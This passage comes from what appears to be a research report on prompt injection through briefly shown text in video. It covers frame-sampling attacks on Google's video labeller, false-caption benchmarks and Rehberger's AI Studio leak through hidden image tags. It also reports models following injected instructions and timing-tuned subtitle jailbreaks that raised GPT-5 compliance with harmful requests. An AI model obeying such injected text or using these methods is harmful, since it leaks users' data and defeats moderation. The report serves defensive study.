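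At normal speed, even people who knew the word "rats" was in the advertisement had trouble seeing it. California Healthline's *AD WARS* quotes a defender of the advertisement who had just watched it five times in a row, looking hard for the word, and couldn't find it. George W. Bush's chief media consultant said he hadn't known about the image. In *Bush Uses Subliminal Messages*, for National Public Radio, Inskeep (2000) judged the word barely noticeable at full speed, particularly to a viewer who wasn't looking for it. With slow playback, anyone could stop on the frame and read the four large letters.

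People still dispute whether someone put the word there on purpose. The party said it was a fragment of "bureaucrats", and Bush said that one frame out of 900 hardly made a conspiracy. Ray Strother, a Democratic consultant who led the American Association of Political Consultants, thought it could not have been an accident because campaigns scrutinise every frame of such an ad.

Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting. The FCC wrote to 217 television stations that might have aired the advertisement, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*. It asked whether station executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had aired the advertisement anyway. In March 2001 the FCC's Enforcement Bureau issued a letter about the complaint, *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*.

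The word became public even though it was shown for only a single frame, probably in large part because the video had so many viewers. Suppose each viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing a flashed word and reporting it. A lone reviewer will almost certainly miss it, but among 50,000 independent viewers, the chance that at least one reports it is above 99%. A file that one employee uploads for a summary doesn't get the accidental scrutiny that a popular public video does.

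### The subliminal advertising myth

The RATS story became a scandal partly because many people believed that hidden messages could control behaviour. That belief goes back to 1957, when James Vicary, a New York market researcher, claimed he had sold popcorn and Coca-Cola to cinema audiences by flashing messages too brief to see. According to an undated University of Washington press release, the claim is now widely believed to be a hoax, and Vicary's two-word messages appear too complex for unconscious thought to decipher.

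Words shown briefly can affect people, but the effects are much smaller than making them buy popcorn. A masked word can speed up a person's response to a related word. Science News' *Dirty Rats* reports later psychological research suggesting that the RATS spot may have lowered viewers' opinions of Gore. Even if that finding holds up, it doesn't show that a brief command can make people buy something.

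A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (2000) doubted that the word was subliminal, arguing that a thirtieth of a second is long enough to see a word unless another stimulus immediately masks it. In the advertisement, though, more moving fragments of text surrounded that frame and may have masked the word. The commentary is also about what a person could see, and many people won't see the word, like the man who watched five times without spotting it.

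Temporal prompt injection doesn't depend on subliminal influence, so debunking Vicary does nothing to make the attack less plausible.

### How reviewers watch

Reviewers often have worse viewing conditions than a television audience. They may skim, raise the playback speed, look only at thumbnails or read a machine-written summary. Few published studies measure how common these habits are among moderators, but the effect of each on brief text is easy to calculate.

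At double speed, the three-frame insert lasts 50 milliseconds instead of 100. People recognise pictures fairly well at 100 milliseconds, but 50 is at the edge of the disputed range. The player may also drop frames. If it can display only 30 frames per second, it has to skip every second frame of a 30-frames-per-second video at double speed, so text in a single frame has a 50% chance of not appearing on the reviewer's screen.

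Skimming a video or checking its thumbnails mostly reduces the chance that the text appears on screen at all. Someone who watches 15 seconds of a one-minute clip has roughly a one in four chance of playing the moment with the text, and may still not notice it. A strip of ten evenly spaced thumbnails has a 1.7% chance of including the three-frame insert, by the same formula as for sampled frames. If a thumbnail does include it, the reviewer, like the model, gets a still image with no time limit, although the letters may be too small to read.

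Relying on a model's summaries or flags is a different kind of problem, because the attack can then interfere with its own detection if nobody watches clips that the model has approved. Multiplying the chance that the model follows an instruction by the chance that a person misses it would then understate the risk, because a person is more likely to miss an instruction that the model has followed.

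The RATS case suggests that professional review doesn't reliably catch single frames either. The ad aired on many stations, and a senior member of the campaign it supported said he was unaware of the image. Stations and campaigns review ads for claims, taste and legal trouble, which they can do at normal speed, but finding a single frame takes slow playback or a scan of every frame.

### Patterns that people read and models miss

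People aren't always at a disadvantage. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a benchmark of 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black-and-white noise. To display a word, the software moves the noise inside the letters in one direction and the noise outside them in the opposite direction. The word is visible during playback because the visual system groups dots that move together, but it disappears when the video is paused.

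The videos include 210 with words, 184 with objects and 57 with moving scenes. Six people watched all of them and identified 98% correctly overall. All 29 models the researchers list, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%, even when the prompt explained that only changes over time made the content visible. Some models in the Qwen family kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

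Sampling explains only part of this. When the researchers reduced the frame rate, people's average accuracy fell from about 95% at 20 frames per second to 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and zero at 1, so a model that receives one frame per second gets a video that people couldn't read either. But the four models in this test still scored 0% at 30 frames per second.

Two open models still scored 0% after training on 400 of the videos. The researchers also used a conventional motion-detection program to find the boundaries between noise moving in different directions, and drew those boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o rose to 59% and Qwen2-VL-7B to 52%, although both stayed below 4% on moving scenes. The models could often recognise the shapes once another program had turned motion into outlines, but they could not extract the shapes from the motion themselves.

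Those models are old, but somewhat newer ones did little better on a similar test. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 browser puzzles from three-second looping videos, again with text, objects or actions that only motion reveals. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time, while the best AI agent scored 16.8%, about what guessing would give. The agents used models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. However, they worked from screenshots of the browser, so their low scores may reflect how few frames they received as much as what the models can perceive. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

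Video models do make some use of time. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on paired questions about videos in which the objects are visible in individual frames. The model scored 71.7% with 32 frames in order, 7.7% with the same frames shuffled and 6.8% with a single frame. On *TimeBlind* (2026), another benchmark that requires information about timing, GPT-5 scored 46.3% with the video and 4.5% with one random frame. These models can compare visible things across frames, which is a different task from finding a shape that no single frame contains.

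For a defender, SpookyBench poses nearly the opposite problem to the RATS advertisement. Its words can't inject an instruction into a model that can't read them, but they could carry a message to viewers past an automated moderator. Pausing on each frame reveals a flashed word, but a word made of moving noise is readable only while the video plays, so a reviewer who wants to find both has to watch the video at normal speed and also step through it.

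## Outside tests of deployed video services

In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington tested Google's Cloud Video Intelligence, a commercial service, by inserting pictures into videos, uploading them and comparing the results. The service takes a video file and returns labels for what it contains, such as "Wildlife" or "Zoo". It also divides the video into shots, the continuous stretches between cuts, and labels each one. The inserted pictures contained no instructions, so these tests are evidence about which frames a deployed service samples and how much weight it gives them.

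### Unrelated pictures in three sample videos

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, tested the service on three videos from Google's demonstration website, "Animals", "GoogleFiber" and "JaneGoodall". The service's labels for the original animal video included "Animal", "Wildlife" and "Zoo". The researchers then inserted a picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop once every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. After this change, all the labels for the video as a whole described the inserted picture.

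Later that year, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, with the picture in the first frame of every second. The table gives the top labels from both studies and their confidence scores, which are the service's own ratings of how likely each label is to be right.

| Inserted picture | Top label | Score, once every two seconds | Score, once every second |
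|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi | 98% | 98% |
| Building, in "Animals" | Building | 89% | 97% |
| Building, in the other two videos | Classical architecture | 95% | 95% |
| Plate of food | Pasta or Noodle | 99% | 99% |
| Laptop | Laptop | 91% | 98% |

The scores hardly varied between videos. The laptop, for instance, scored 91% in all three at the lower insertion rate. Changing the label of every shot required one insert per second.

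The service was in beta at the time, and Google didn't use it for YouTube or its other products, according to Marketing Dive. The results therefore applied to developers building search or moderation tools on the service. Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* reported that the team hadn't worked out why the attack succeeded. The first paper specified only that the picture had to go "in appropriate places".

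### From labels to sampling points

Hosseini and colleagues found the explanation in the second study. They first uploaded the same file several times and got identical labels, scores and shot boundaries each time, so any difference in the output had to come from a difference in the file.

They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building. They also made altered versions in which a picture of a car replaced one frame of every second, with a version for each frame position. When the car was in the first frame, all the labels were about cars, starting with "Audi", "Vehicle" and "Car". In every other version, the labels were about buildings. With the car in the second frame, the service returned the same ten labels as for the original video, but two had swapped places, perhaps because re-encoding had slightly changed the neighbouring frames.

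The design is strong because every altered version contained the car in the same number of frames, so a service that averaged over the whole video would have labelled them all alike. The researchers got the same result with videos that differed in content, length, frame rate, quality and compression format. They concluded that the service used only the first frame of each second to label a video.

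Google Cloud's documentation page *Analyze videos for labels* supports part of this conclusion, giving a sampling rate of one frame per second for frame-level labels. It doesn't specify which frame is sampled, so the evidence for the first frame comes only from the experiment.

If the service already sampled this way during the first study, a picture inserted every two seconds took up 2% of the video but half of the sampled frames. This 25-fold overrepresentation matches the earlier formula Δ/d for a one-second interval and a frame lasting 0.04 seconds. The other half of the sampled frames still showed the original footage, but none of the labels described it. This is probably because thirty copies of one picture all support the same few labels, while thirty frames of varied footage support many different ones. When the researchers inserted the picture less often, some videos got a mixture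 of labels.

They also tried subtler changes:

- Blending the picture into the sampled frame at 25% strength, with the original frame at 75%, still produced only labels for the inserted picture.
- Changing 5% of the pixel values in the first frame of each second to black or white extremes produced irrelevant labels, although the attacker couldn't choose which ones.
- Adversarial examples, images with small pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier, didn't fool the service. The researchers had expected video compression to filter out such changes.

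The service also returned the same output when the researchers replaced the soundtrack, so a moderation tool built on it would have missed anything objectionable in the audio.

### The shot detector caught every insert

The service took its labels from one frame per second but apparently checked every frame for cuts. It reported the unaltered building video as a single shot and each version with a car as 60 shots, one per second, whichever frame the car was in. It had therefore detected a sudden change even when the inserted picture did not affect the labels, but its output did not flag 60 shots in a one-minute video as suspicious.

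Hosseini and colleagues could mostly reproduce the shot boundaries with a simple program. For each frame, it counts how many pixels have each shade of grey, then adds up the differences from the previous frame's counts:

v = Σ |H(t) − H(t−1)|,

where H(t) is the set of counts for frame t and the sum runs over all the shades. A large peak in v marks a cut. A similar program could serve as a cheap full-rate scan for flashed frames, but it would need different settings. The researchers' version discarded shots shorter than ten frames, which makes sense for finding scenes but would throw out a three-frame insert.

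Such a scan would also raise false alarms. Brightening a single frame by 10 levels out of 255 made Google's service report a cut. An attacker can also avoid detection to some extent, since the researchers hid real cuts by averaging the frames around them. Smoothing flashed text this way would spread it over several frames and make it fainter, possibly too faint for a model to read.

### What viewers were assumed to see

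The researchers didn't show the altered videos to any viewers. They assumed that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in an image, a figure from a 2007 study of brain activity by Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene. One frame at 25 frames per second lasts 40 milliseconds, so they reasoned that viewers wouldn't perceive what the inserted picture showed.

This is doubtful. The same passage cites experiments by Potter and colleagues in which people detected pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds at better than chance. The picture also reappeared every second or two, so a viewer of a one-minute clip had 30 to 60 chances to recognise it, and would probably notice a regular flicker even without recognising the picture.

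The share of altered frames is a poor guide to what people notice. The first paper called the change "hardly noticeable" because it affected only one frame in 50, and the University of Washington gave the same reason in its news article about the study. But people found the "RATS" frame, which was one in 900.

Hosseini and colleagues required that viewers still be able to follow the original video, which they almost certainly can with one foreign frame inserted per second. An unnoticeable insert was described as preferable, but it was not required. For temporal prompt injection, the text must also go unnoticed.

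### Random sampling as a defense

Hosseini and colleagues proposed that the service keep sampling one frame per second but choose each frame at random. An attacker could then no longer fill the labeller's whole input by altering one frame in 25. Random choice would also make the sampling method harder to infer, because the same file would give different outputs.

They calculated how often such a sampler would still pick an altered frame. Suppose a video has r frames per second, the attacker replaces K of them in each second, and the service picks L frames at random from each second. The chance of picking at least one altered frame in a given second is

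P = 1 − ∏ (r − K − i)/(r − i), for i from 0 to L − 1.

If a service samples one frame per second, its chance of sampling an altered frame is K/r, where K is the number of altered frames and r is the video's frame rate. For a single altered frame at 25 frames per second, the chance is 4%. Sampling ten frames per second raises it to 40%.

The researchers couldn't change Google's sampler, so they tested the idea indirectly by replacing two random frames in every second with the picture. A fixed sampler picks randomly placed frames as often as a random sampler picks frames in fixed places. At 25 frames per second, about five of the 60 frames sampled from a one-minute video would show the picture. The service returned mostly the original labels and none for the inserted picture.

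The paper concludes that random sampling wouldn't reduce performance, but it gives no success rate, accuracy score or number of videos for this test. The indirect test also couldn't show whether random sampling misses short scenes. With a random frame from each second, neighbouring sampled frames can be almost two seconds apart, so the sampler could miss a scene lasting a second and a half that fixed sampling would always catch.

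Random sampling does little against text that appears often. Take text that occupies one frame in every second of a one-minute video. If the sampler picks independently in each second, the capture probability is

1 − (1 − 1/25)⁶⁰ ≈ 91%,

and on average 2.4 of the 60 sampled frames contain the text. For a labeller this hardly matters, since about five frames weren't enough to change the labels. A language model, however, might follow an instruction it receives only once.

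For repeated text, random sampling can help an attacker who doesn't know the sampling points. If the text sits at the same position in every second and the sampler always takes the first frame, the attacker has a one in 25 chance of guessing the right position. A correct guess puts the text in all 60 sampled frames, and a wrong one puts it in none. Random sampling replaces that 4% chance with a 91% chance of getting the text into at least one frame. It prevents inserted frames from dominating a labeller's sample, but a defender who wants to keep brief instructions away from a language model needs a way to find or neutralise them.

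### From labels to instructions

The 2017 studies show that Cloud Video Intelligence, a deployed service, sampled inserted frames and gave them far more weight than their share of screen time. The service could return wrong labels but couldn't carry out instructions, so the studies don't measure how often a model follows an inserted instruction. They also didn't test whether the service could read text, and their inserts recurred throughout the video, whereas a brief instruction might appear only once.

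Google ended support for the Video Intelligence API on September 14, 2026, and will shut it down a year later, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, which recommends moving to Gemini. Gemini also samples one frame per second by default, but it can read text and follow instructions. A company that switches its moderation tool to Gemini therefore takes on a risk of prompt injection that the old labeller didn't have.

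### Current products

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no publicly documented incidents in which text shown briefly in a video manipulated a deployed AI product. The closest case is a researcher's demonstration from August 2024, in which the text appeared in the video's frames but may have stayed on screen for longer.

*Google AI Studio*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how an injected instruction can leak data from AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini. In his main example, someone uploads a set of employee performance reviews, and one file contains an injected instruction. Gemini's answer then includes image tags, which are web code that tells a browser to fetch a picture. The pictures' addresses point to the attacker's server and contain summaries of the other reviews, so the browser sends the summaries to the attacker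 when it tries to load the pictures. Making the pictures transparent and one pixel wide hides the leak from the user.

Rehberger then triggered the same kind of leak with a video that had the instruction in its frames. This shows that a deployed product sampled, read and followed on-screen text. But he didn't report how long the text was visible or how many attempts he made, so the demonstration can't be used to estimate a capture probability or a following rate.

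Google fixed the problem within 24 hours of Rehberger raising it publicly with one of its employees. AI Studio began displaying image tags as plain text instead of loading the pictures. This blocked the leak but did not make Gemini less likely to follow instructions shown in a frame.

Several other disclosures are easy to confuse with injection through video frames. In an earlier demonstration, Embrace The Red put an instruction in a YouTube transcript, which ChatGPT read through a plugin, so the attack didn't depend on the video's images. SafeBreach (2026) manipulated Gemini through notifications from messaging apps, and video was involved only because one possible effect was to start a video stream. The image-scaling attack from Trail of Bits is more similar to frame injection because preprocessing revealed text that the user hadn't seen, but it used a still image.

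Attackers use prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An attacker has good reason to prefer email to video, because an assistant that processes an email normally receives all of its text, while a video sampler may skip instructions shown for only a few frames.

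### What vendors test

AI companies publish many prompt injection results, but apparently none specifically for video. Many of the figures are in system cards, where developers report a model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to one of these cards. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat. When the instruction was hidden in content that an agent processed, the average attack success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the related Terra model and 2.94% for Luna, another related model.

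Other companies test different attack routes, so their figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat's comparison of four vendors lists Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, including one with 129 browser environments, and an OpenAI test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google DeepMind (2025) described automated attacks on Gemini while it used tools. Google also has human testers attack the version of Gemini built into its Workspace office software.

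The lack of an injection figure for video matters more for Google, which chooses the frames for Gemini by default, than for OpenAI, which leaves that choice to application developers. Google's injection results for other kinds of content don't reflect the chance that the sampler misses the text or the detail lost when the software shrinks a frame.

The absence of documented incidents is weak evidence that none have happened. Someone who receives a manipulated summary may take it for an ordinary mistake and has little reason to check the video frame by frame. Even an investigator who suspects an injection may not be able to find out which frames the software sampled.

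## Experiments on whether models read and trust on-screen text

To test whether models read brief text, researchers have hidden a single frame in a long video and asked the model about it. To test whether models trust on-screen text, they have added false captions and checked whether the model's answers match the caption or the picture.

### Finding one frame in a long video

In the original needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hid a passphrase in a long document and asked a language model to find it. In 2024, Google adapted the test to video for Gemini 1.5 Pro by placing a secret word in a single frame of a video many hours long. The model found the word when asked.

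Google's demonstration used only one needle and haystack, or at most a handful, according to *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (2024), whose own benchmark has 280,000 such pairs made from still images. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) disputed how far Google's result generalised, because leading models of the time did badly when the hidden visual information was less trivial.

Later tests were easier to repeat. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (2024) inserted five images, each with its own question, as single frames into hours-long videos. In *LongVILA* (2024), a model built for long videos answered 99.8% of such questions correctly across 6,000 frames, while a baseline limited to 32 frames failed beyond that length. *VideoChat-Flash* (January 2025) called the test too easy, since many models scored above 99%, and proposed a harder version in which the model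 has to follow a trail of several images. The largest model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) scored 100% on videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% at about two hours. Finding one conspicuous frame is therefore nearly solved for models that can take in enough frames.

These scores assume that the frame has been sampled. Sampling one frame per second would miss most single-frame needles, so no model could score 100% unless the testers made sure the needle was among the sampled frames. *Mavors* (2025) describes thinning each video first and then replacing one of the remaining frames. It predicts reliable results only if the thinning doesn't remove essential frames.

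The tester also asks about the needle, which a person who wants a summary wouldn't do. *NeMo* (2025) points out that a model could in theory pass many needle tests by cutting the video into segments and checking each one for the needle, which only works when the question specifies what to look for. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would mention or use the same text when asked about something else.

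Many of the later needles are also pictures, so they are weaker evidence about whether models can read a written phrase. Legibility also depends on resolution. Qwen3-VL fitted two hours of video at one frame per second, or 7,200 frames, into about a million tokens, which is roughly 140 per frame. Gemini's current default is 70, so text that one model can read in such a test may be illegible to another.

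### False captions

Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, tested what happens when on-screen text contradicts the scene. In April 2026 they released VisualTextTrap, a benchmark of 6,057 samples from the existing datasets LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. Each sample pairs a video with a multiple-choice question about timing, actions, objects or positions.

The samples come in three conditions: no added text, a caption that agrees with the video, and a caption that contradicts it. The agreeing captions help identify models that reject whatever a caption claims. To make the contradictory captions, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question and a wrong option, and it wrote a short description based on that option. Software then drew the description on every frame, in varying colours and positions that didn't cover the part of the picture needed to answer.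 Human reviewers checked the annotations.

Each false caption also has a conflict level:

| Level | How the caption conflicts with the video | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes side details without directly denying the answer | An unrelated object in the scene |
| 2 | Assigns an action or state to the wrong person or thing | The wrong person opens the door |
| 3 | Gives the right object a wrong property | Yellow sauce instead of reddish-brown |
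| 4 | Describes something incompatible with the answer | On the floor instead of on the table |
| 5 | States the direct opposite | Right instead of left |

The main measure is the Hallucination Resistance Rate (HRR):

HRR = Σ Cᵢ / N,

where N is the number of samples with a contradicting caption, and Cᵢ is 1 if the model answers sample i correctly and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, the HRR is ordinary accuracy on those samples. A model that can't answer the question even without a caption also gets a low score, so the HRR is most useful alongside two other figures: accuracy without text, and how often the model picks the caption's answer.

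One question is what happens when a baby elephant chases a group of ducks. The options are that the elephant falls to the ground, the ducks fly away, the elephant jumps into water, or the elephant crashes into a tree. In the video the elephant falls, but the added caption describes it jumping into water, which is a level 4 conflict.

A model has to follow the elephant through several frames to answer from the picture, and the fall may be visible in only one or two of them. The caption appears in all of them and nearly repeats the option about water, so a model that matches words to options will choose that one, even if its visual input contains enough information to identify the fall.

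Qi and colleagues measured this displacement by comparing the probability a model gave each option with and without the false caption. In the large majority of samples, the correct answer became less probable and the caption's answer more probable. If the captions had merely confused the model, the lost probability would have spread across all the wrong options.

### Results by model

The table gives the HRR on each dataset, and how often each model chose the caption's answer on VideoMME. The last row is for the researchers' proposed remedy, built on Qwen3-VL-8B.

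| Model | HRR, LLaVA-Video | HRR, VideoMME | HRR, TemporalBench | Chose caption's answer, VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with remedy | 77.1% | 42.6% | 52.7% | 39.8% |

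False captions reduced Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy far less than that of the open models, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For Qwen3-VL-235B on VideoMME, an appendix gives a 41.8-point gap between accuracy with and without false captions, while the main results give a drop of 12.7 points. For Gemini-3.1-Pro on the same dataset, the two figures are 15.3 and 0.7 points. The appendix may use a different subset of samples, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

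Some of the main results can't be right as printed. On LLaVA-Video, Qwen3-VL-235B is reported to have answered 50.2% of the samples correctly and given the false caption's answer on 60.1%, which adds up to more than 100%. InternVL3.5's figures have the same problem. Other measures in the same rows imply HRRs of about 33% and 30% for these two models, instead of roughly 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B and 30B, whose figures on that dataset are consistent, still support the finding that false captions mislead open models.

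True captions had a large effect too. On VideoMME, the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with true captions and with false captions was 1.4 times its accuracy with no caption. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the gap was less than a twentieth of its accuracy with no caption. The smaller model seems to rely on the text whether or not it is true.

As captions contradicted the scene more strongly, the share of Gemini-3.1-Pro's errors that matched the caption fell by 10% to 32%, depending on the dataset, while the share for Qwen3-VL-30B rose by 3% to 39%. Gemini may be better at discounting captions that plainly don't fit the scene. If so, subtly false captions are the greater risk for it.

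VisualTextTrap can't be used to estimate the effect of brief text, because its captions are on every frame. The model receives the caption in every sampled frame, whereas it might receive brief text once or not at all. Qi and colleagues didn't vary the number of captioned frames, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain if only one frame had a caption.

### A remedy with two encoders

The proposed remedy processes the text and the scene separately. Two frozen copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, one specialised in on-screen text and the other in the scene, receive the same frames. For each of 32 selected image patches, the system passes on the text representation, the scene representation and the difference between them. It also calculates how similar the two representations are. When they disagree, a router gives more weight to a classifier that identifies the type of conflict, and sends these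 representations and their difference to one of four small networks trained on timing, actions, objects or positions.

Resistance improved on all three datasets, but unevenly. The HRR rose by 49 points on LLaVA-Video, the source of the remedy's training videos, by 41 on TemporalBench, and by only 14 on VideoMME, where the model still chose the caption's answer 39.8% of the time. On TemporalBench, the percentages for correct answers and the caption's answers add up to 100%, as they would if each question had only two options, although the paper describes four. If there were only two, the model's 52.7% on this dataset is barely better than guessing.

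Removing the difference signal lowered overall accuracy on LLaVA-Video from 77.7% to 70.3%, a larger drop than from removing either the text or the scene representation, so explicitly comparing the two seems to help. Ordinary fine-tuning combined with step-by-step prompting raised the HRR on LLaVA-Video to 55.9%, compared with 77.1% for the remedy.

The remedy may make the model worse at ordinary video. A model's accuracy without captions should equal its HRR plus the reported accuracy drop. On LLaVA-Video, the sum is 87.3% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B and 72.5% with the remedy. Qi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the remedy preserves performance on videos without added text, based on 389 groups of samples that cover all three conditions. Given the inconsistencies elsewhere in the results, it would be worth measuring accuracy on ordinary video directly before adopting the remedy.

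### Benchmarks that find reading difficult

Models do poorly on benchmarks of reading text in video, which seems odd if they read captions well enough to be misled by them. *Do Current Video LLMs Have Strong OCR Abilities?* (Fei, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of 1,028 videos, with questions about the content, position and movement of text. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the conversion of pictured text into characters.) *MME-VideoOCR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then tested 18 models on 2,000 questions about 1,464 videos. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 73.7% correctly, and five models scored below 50%.

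That overall score combines very different tasks. These are the results for the five best models in the study:

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from subtitles | 86–96% |
| Reading text at a specified place | 70–86% |
| Reading scrolling text | 62–70% |
| Combining several subtitles to find an answer | 18–28% |
| Reading a word traced by a moving object | 0% |

Models did well when the answer was in one or a few frames and badly when they had to assemble it from many. *ViTexQA* (Guo, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark made up entirely of questions whose answers must be assembled from many frames. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, Gemini-3 Pro scored 71.6 with the full video and 27.3 with the single most useful frame. Scrolling text was again among the harder categories.

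Scores have since improved. *WeMM-Video* (2026), published in November, reports a score of 81.5% on MME-VideoOCR for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's own 4-billion-parameter model reached 75.0%, slightly above the best score from May 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model that Guo and colleagues trained on their dataset scored 88.1%. It would therefore be out of date to say that video models generally read poorly, although messages spread over many frames remain harder for them.

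The two sets of findings are compatible because they involve different text and different tasks. MME-VideoOCR includes background signs, watermarks and handwriting, and every model in its resolution test read better when the frames were larger. Models that compress visual tokens heavily also did badly, including VideoChat-Flash, whose developers had found needle tests too easy and which scored 47.8%. By contrast, a caption drawn over a video is normally meant to be legible. The VisualTextTrap paper doesn't give the height of its letters, but the open models chose the caption's answer so often that they must have been able to read it.

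Duration also matters. VisualTextTrap repeats a complete sentence on every frame, and a needle appears in full in only one frame. A scrolling message may never be fully visible in any one frame, so a model has to piece it together from several frames.

The tasks also differ in how much precision they require. A reading test may require the exact characters, but a false caption can mislead a model that gets only the gist. Shi and colleagues found that models often correct misspelled words, for instance reading "OFF COURS" as "OFF COURSE". This counts as an error in a transcription test, but it could let injected text work even when compression has damaged a few letters.

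Reading a short sentence in large letters on one sampled frame is therefore closer to the tasks that models do well than to those that lower the benchmark averages. A modest overall reading score isn't evidence that a model will fail to read such a sentence.

### Believing a caption and obeying a command

*QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending image models, distinguishes attacks that make a model treat written text as evidence about a picture from attacks that make it treat the text as an instruction. VisualTextTrap covers only the first kind. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect with spoken words. Adding misleading speech to videos lowered accuracy on every benchmark, including on some purely visual questions, even though the frames were unchanged.

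Relying on a caption is often reasonable, because captions in real videos are usually true and can supply facts that the picture doesn't show. Obeying a command in a video is different, because whoever made the video normally has no authority over the model. A model could believe most captions and still ignore commands, so the rate at which it chooses a caption's answer doesn't measure how often it follows commands.

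The two-encoder remedy might also miss a command. It checks whether the text disagrees with the scene, but an order to approve a loan application doesn't describe what the video shows. Qi and colleagues didn't test the remedy on instructions.

A false caption can do harm even if it contains no instructions. If a moderation model relies on a caption that describes a real assault as a film rehearsal, it may approve the clip. A defense that screens only for commands would miss the caption.

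## Experiments with instructions inserted into video

No published experiment seems to have shown an instruction in a video for less than a second and varied only how long it stayed on screen. This is the main gap in the evidence, because only such an experiment would measure how often models act on text that viewers would probably miss. Existing injection experiments keep the text up for two to five seconds, long enough for viewers to notice it. The best evidence on duration comes from a study of jailbreaking.

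### Subtitles that last a tenth of a second

In *TempJail*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of subtitles affects jailbreaking. In preliminary tests, they showed a harmful request as a subtitle in a five-second video with a white background. The harmless typed prompt only asked the model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, to process the video. The video ran at 10 frames per second and the researchers sampled all 50 frames, so the text always reached the model.

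When the request appeared alone, its duration made little difference. The attack succeeded for 44% of requests on average when the text was on screen for one second, and for 42% when it was on screen for all five seconds. Ten copies of the text worked about as well as fifty. The test used only 50 requests, though, so it could have missed a modest effect.

In other versions, ten lines of dialogue came before the request. In the shortest version, the request was shown for one second and the ten lines shared another second, so each line appeared in a single frame for a tenth of a second, as long as the three-frame insert lasts at 30 frames per second. The attack succeeded 59% of the time when the dialogue was related to the request and 35% when it was unrelated. Only the text in those ten frames differed, so the model must have read at least some of it. The gap between related and unrelated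 dialogue was larger, 30 points rather than 24, when each line stayed up for four frames.

This is fairly strong evidence that a model can read and use text shown for a tenth of a second if the software samples the right frame. But the brief lines were supporting context, and the request itself stayed on screen for at least a second.

The main tests came closer to showing an instruction briefly. The researchers spread the dialogue and the request over the full five seconds and sampled four frames per second. If they kept the same eleven pieces of text, an even split showed each piece for about 0.45 seconds, or one or two sampled frames. With an even split, the attack succeeded for 78% and 84% of requests against Gemini 3.5-Flash on two datasets, and for 12% and 10% against GPT-5. A request counted as a success if any of five responses complied, so the rate for a single run may be lower.

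An optimization program then adjusted the timing, which raised the average success rate against GPT-5 from 11% to 71%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to the timing, but the program could try up to 30 schedules per request and keep the best, while the even split was tried only once. If every schedule had an independent 11% chance, 30 tries would succeed at least once 97% of the time, so much of the increase could come from retrying.

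Sampling fewer frames made this attack only slightly less successful. On one dataset, success against Qwen3-VL-Plus fell from 96% at four frames per second to 88% at two. Two frames per second gives ten frames for eleven pieces of text, so the model must have missed at least one piece. A jailbreak spread over many subtitles can still work when the model misses one, unlike an attack that relies on a single brief instruction.

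The jailbreak rates don't apply to injection. A model resists a jailbreak because the request is harmful, but an injected instruction may be harmless in itself and competes with the user's request.

### The ARGUS benchmark

The most detailed study of injection through video is *ARGUS*, which Lu and colleagues released in December 2025. Its benchmark covers images, video and audio. The video portion uses clips and questions from MSR-VTT, a dataset of short web videos. The researchers wrote an instruction on a still image at the video's resolution, repeated the image to make a three-second segment, and inserted the segment at the start, middle or end of the clip. All the original footage remained, so a model that ignored the insert could still answer the user's question.

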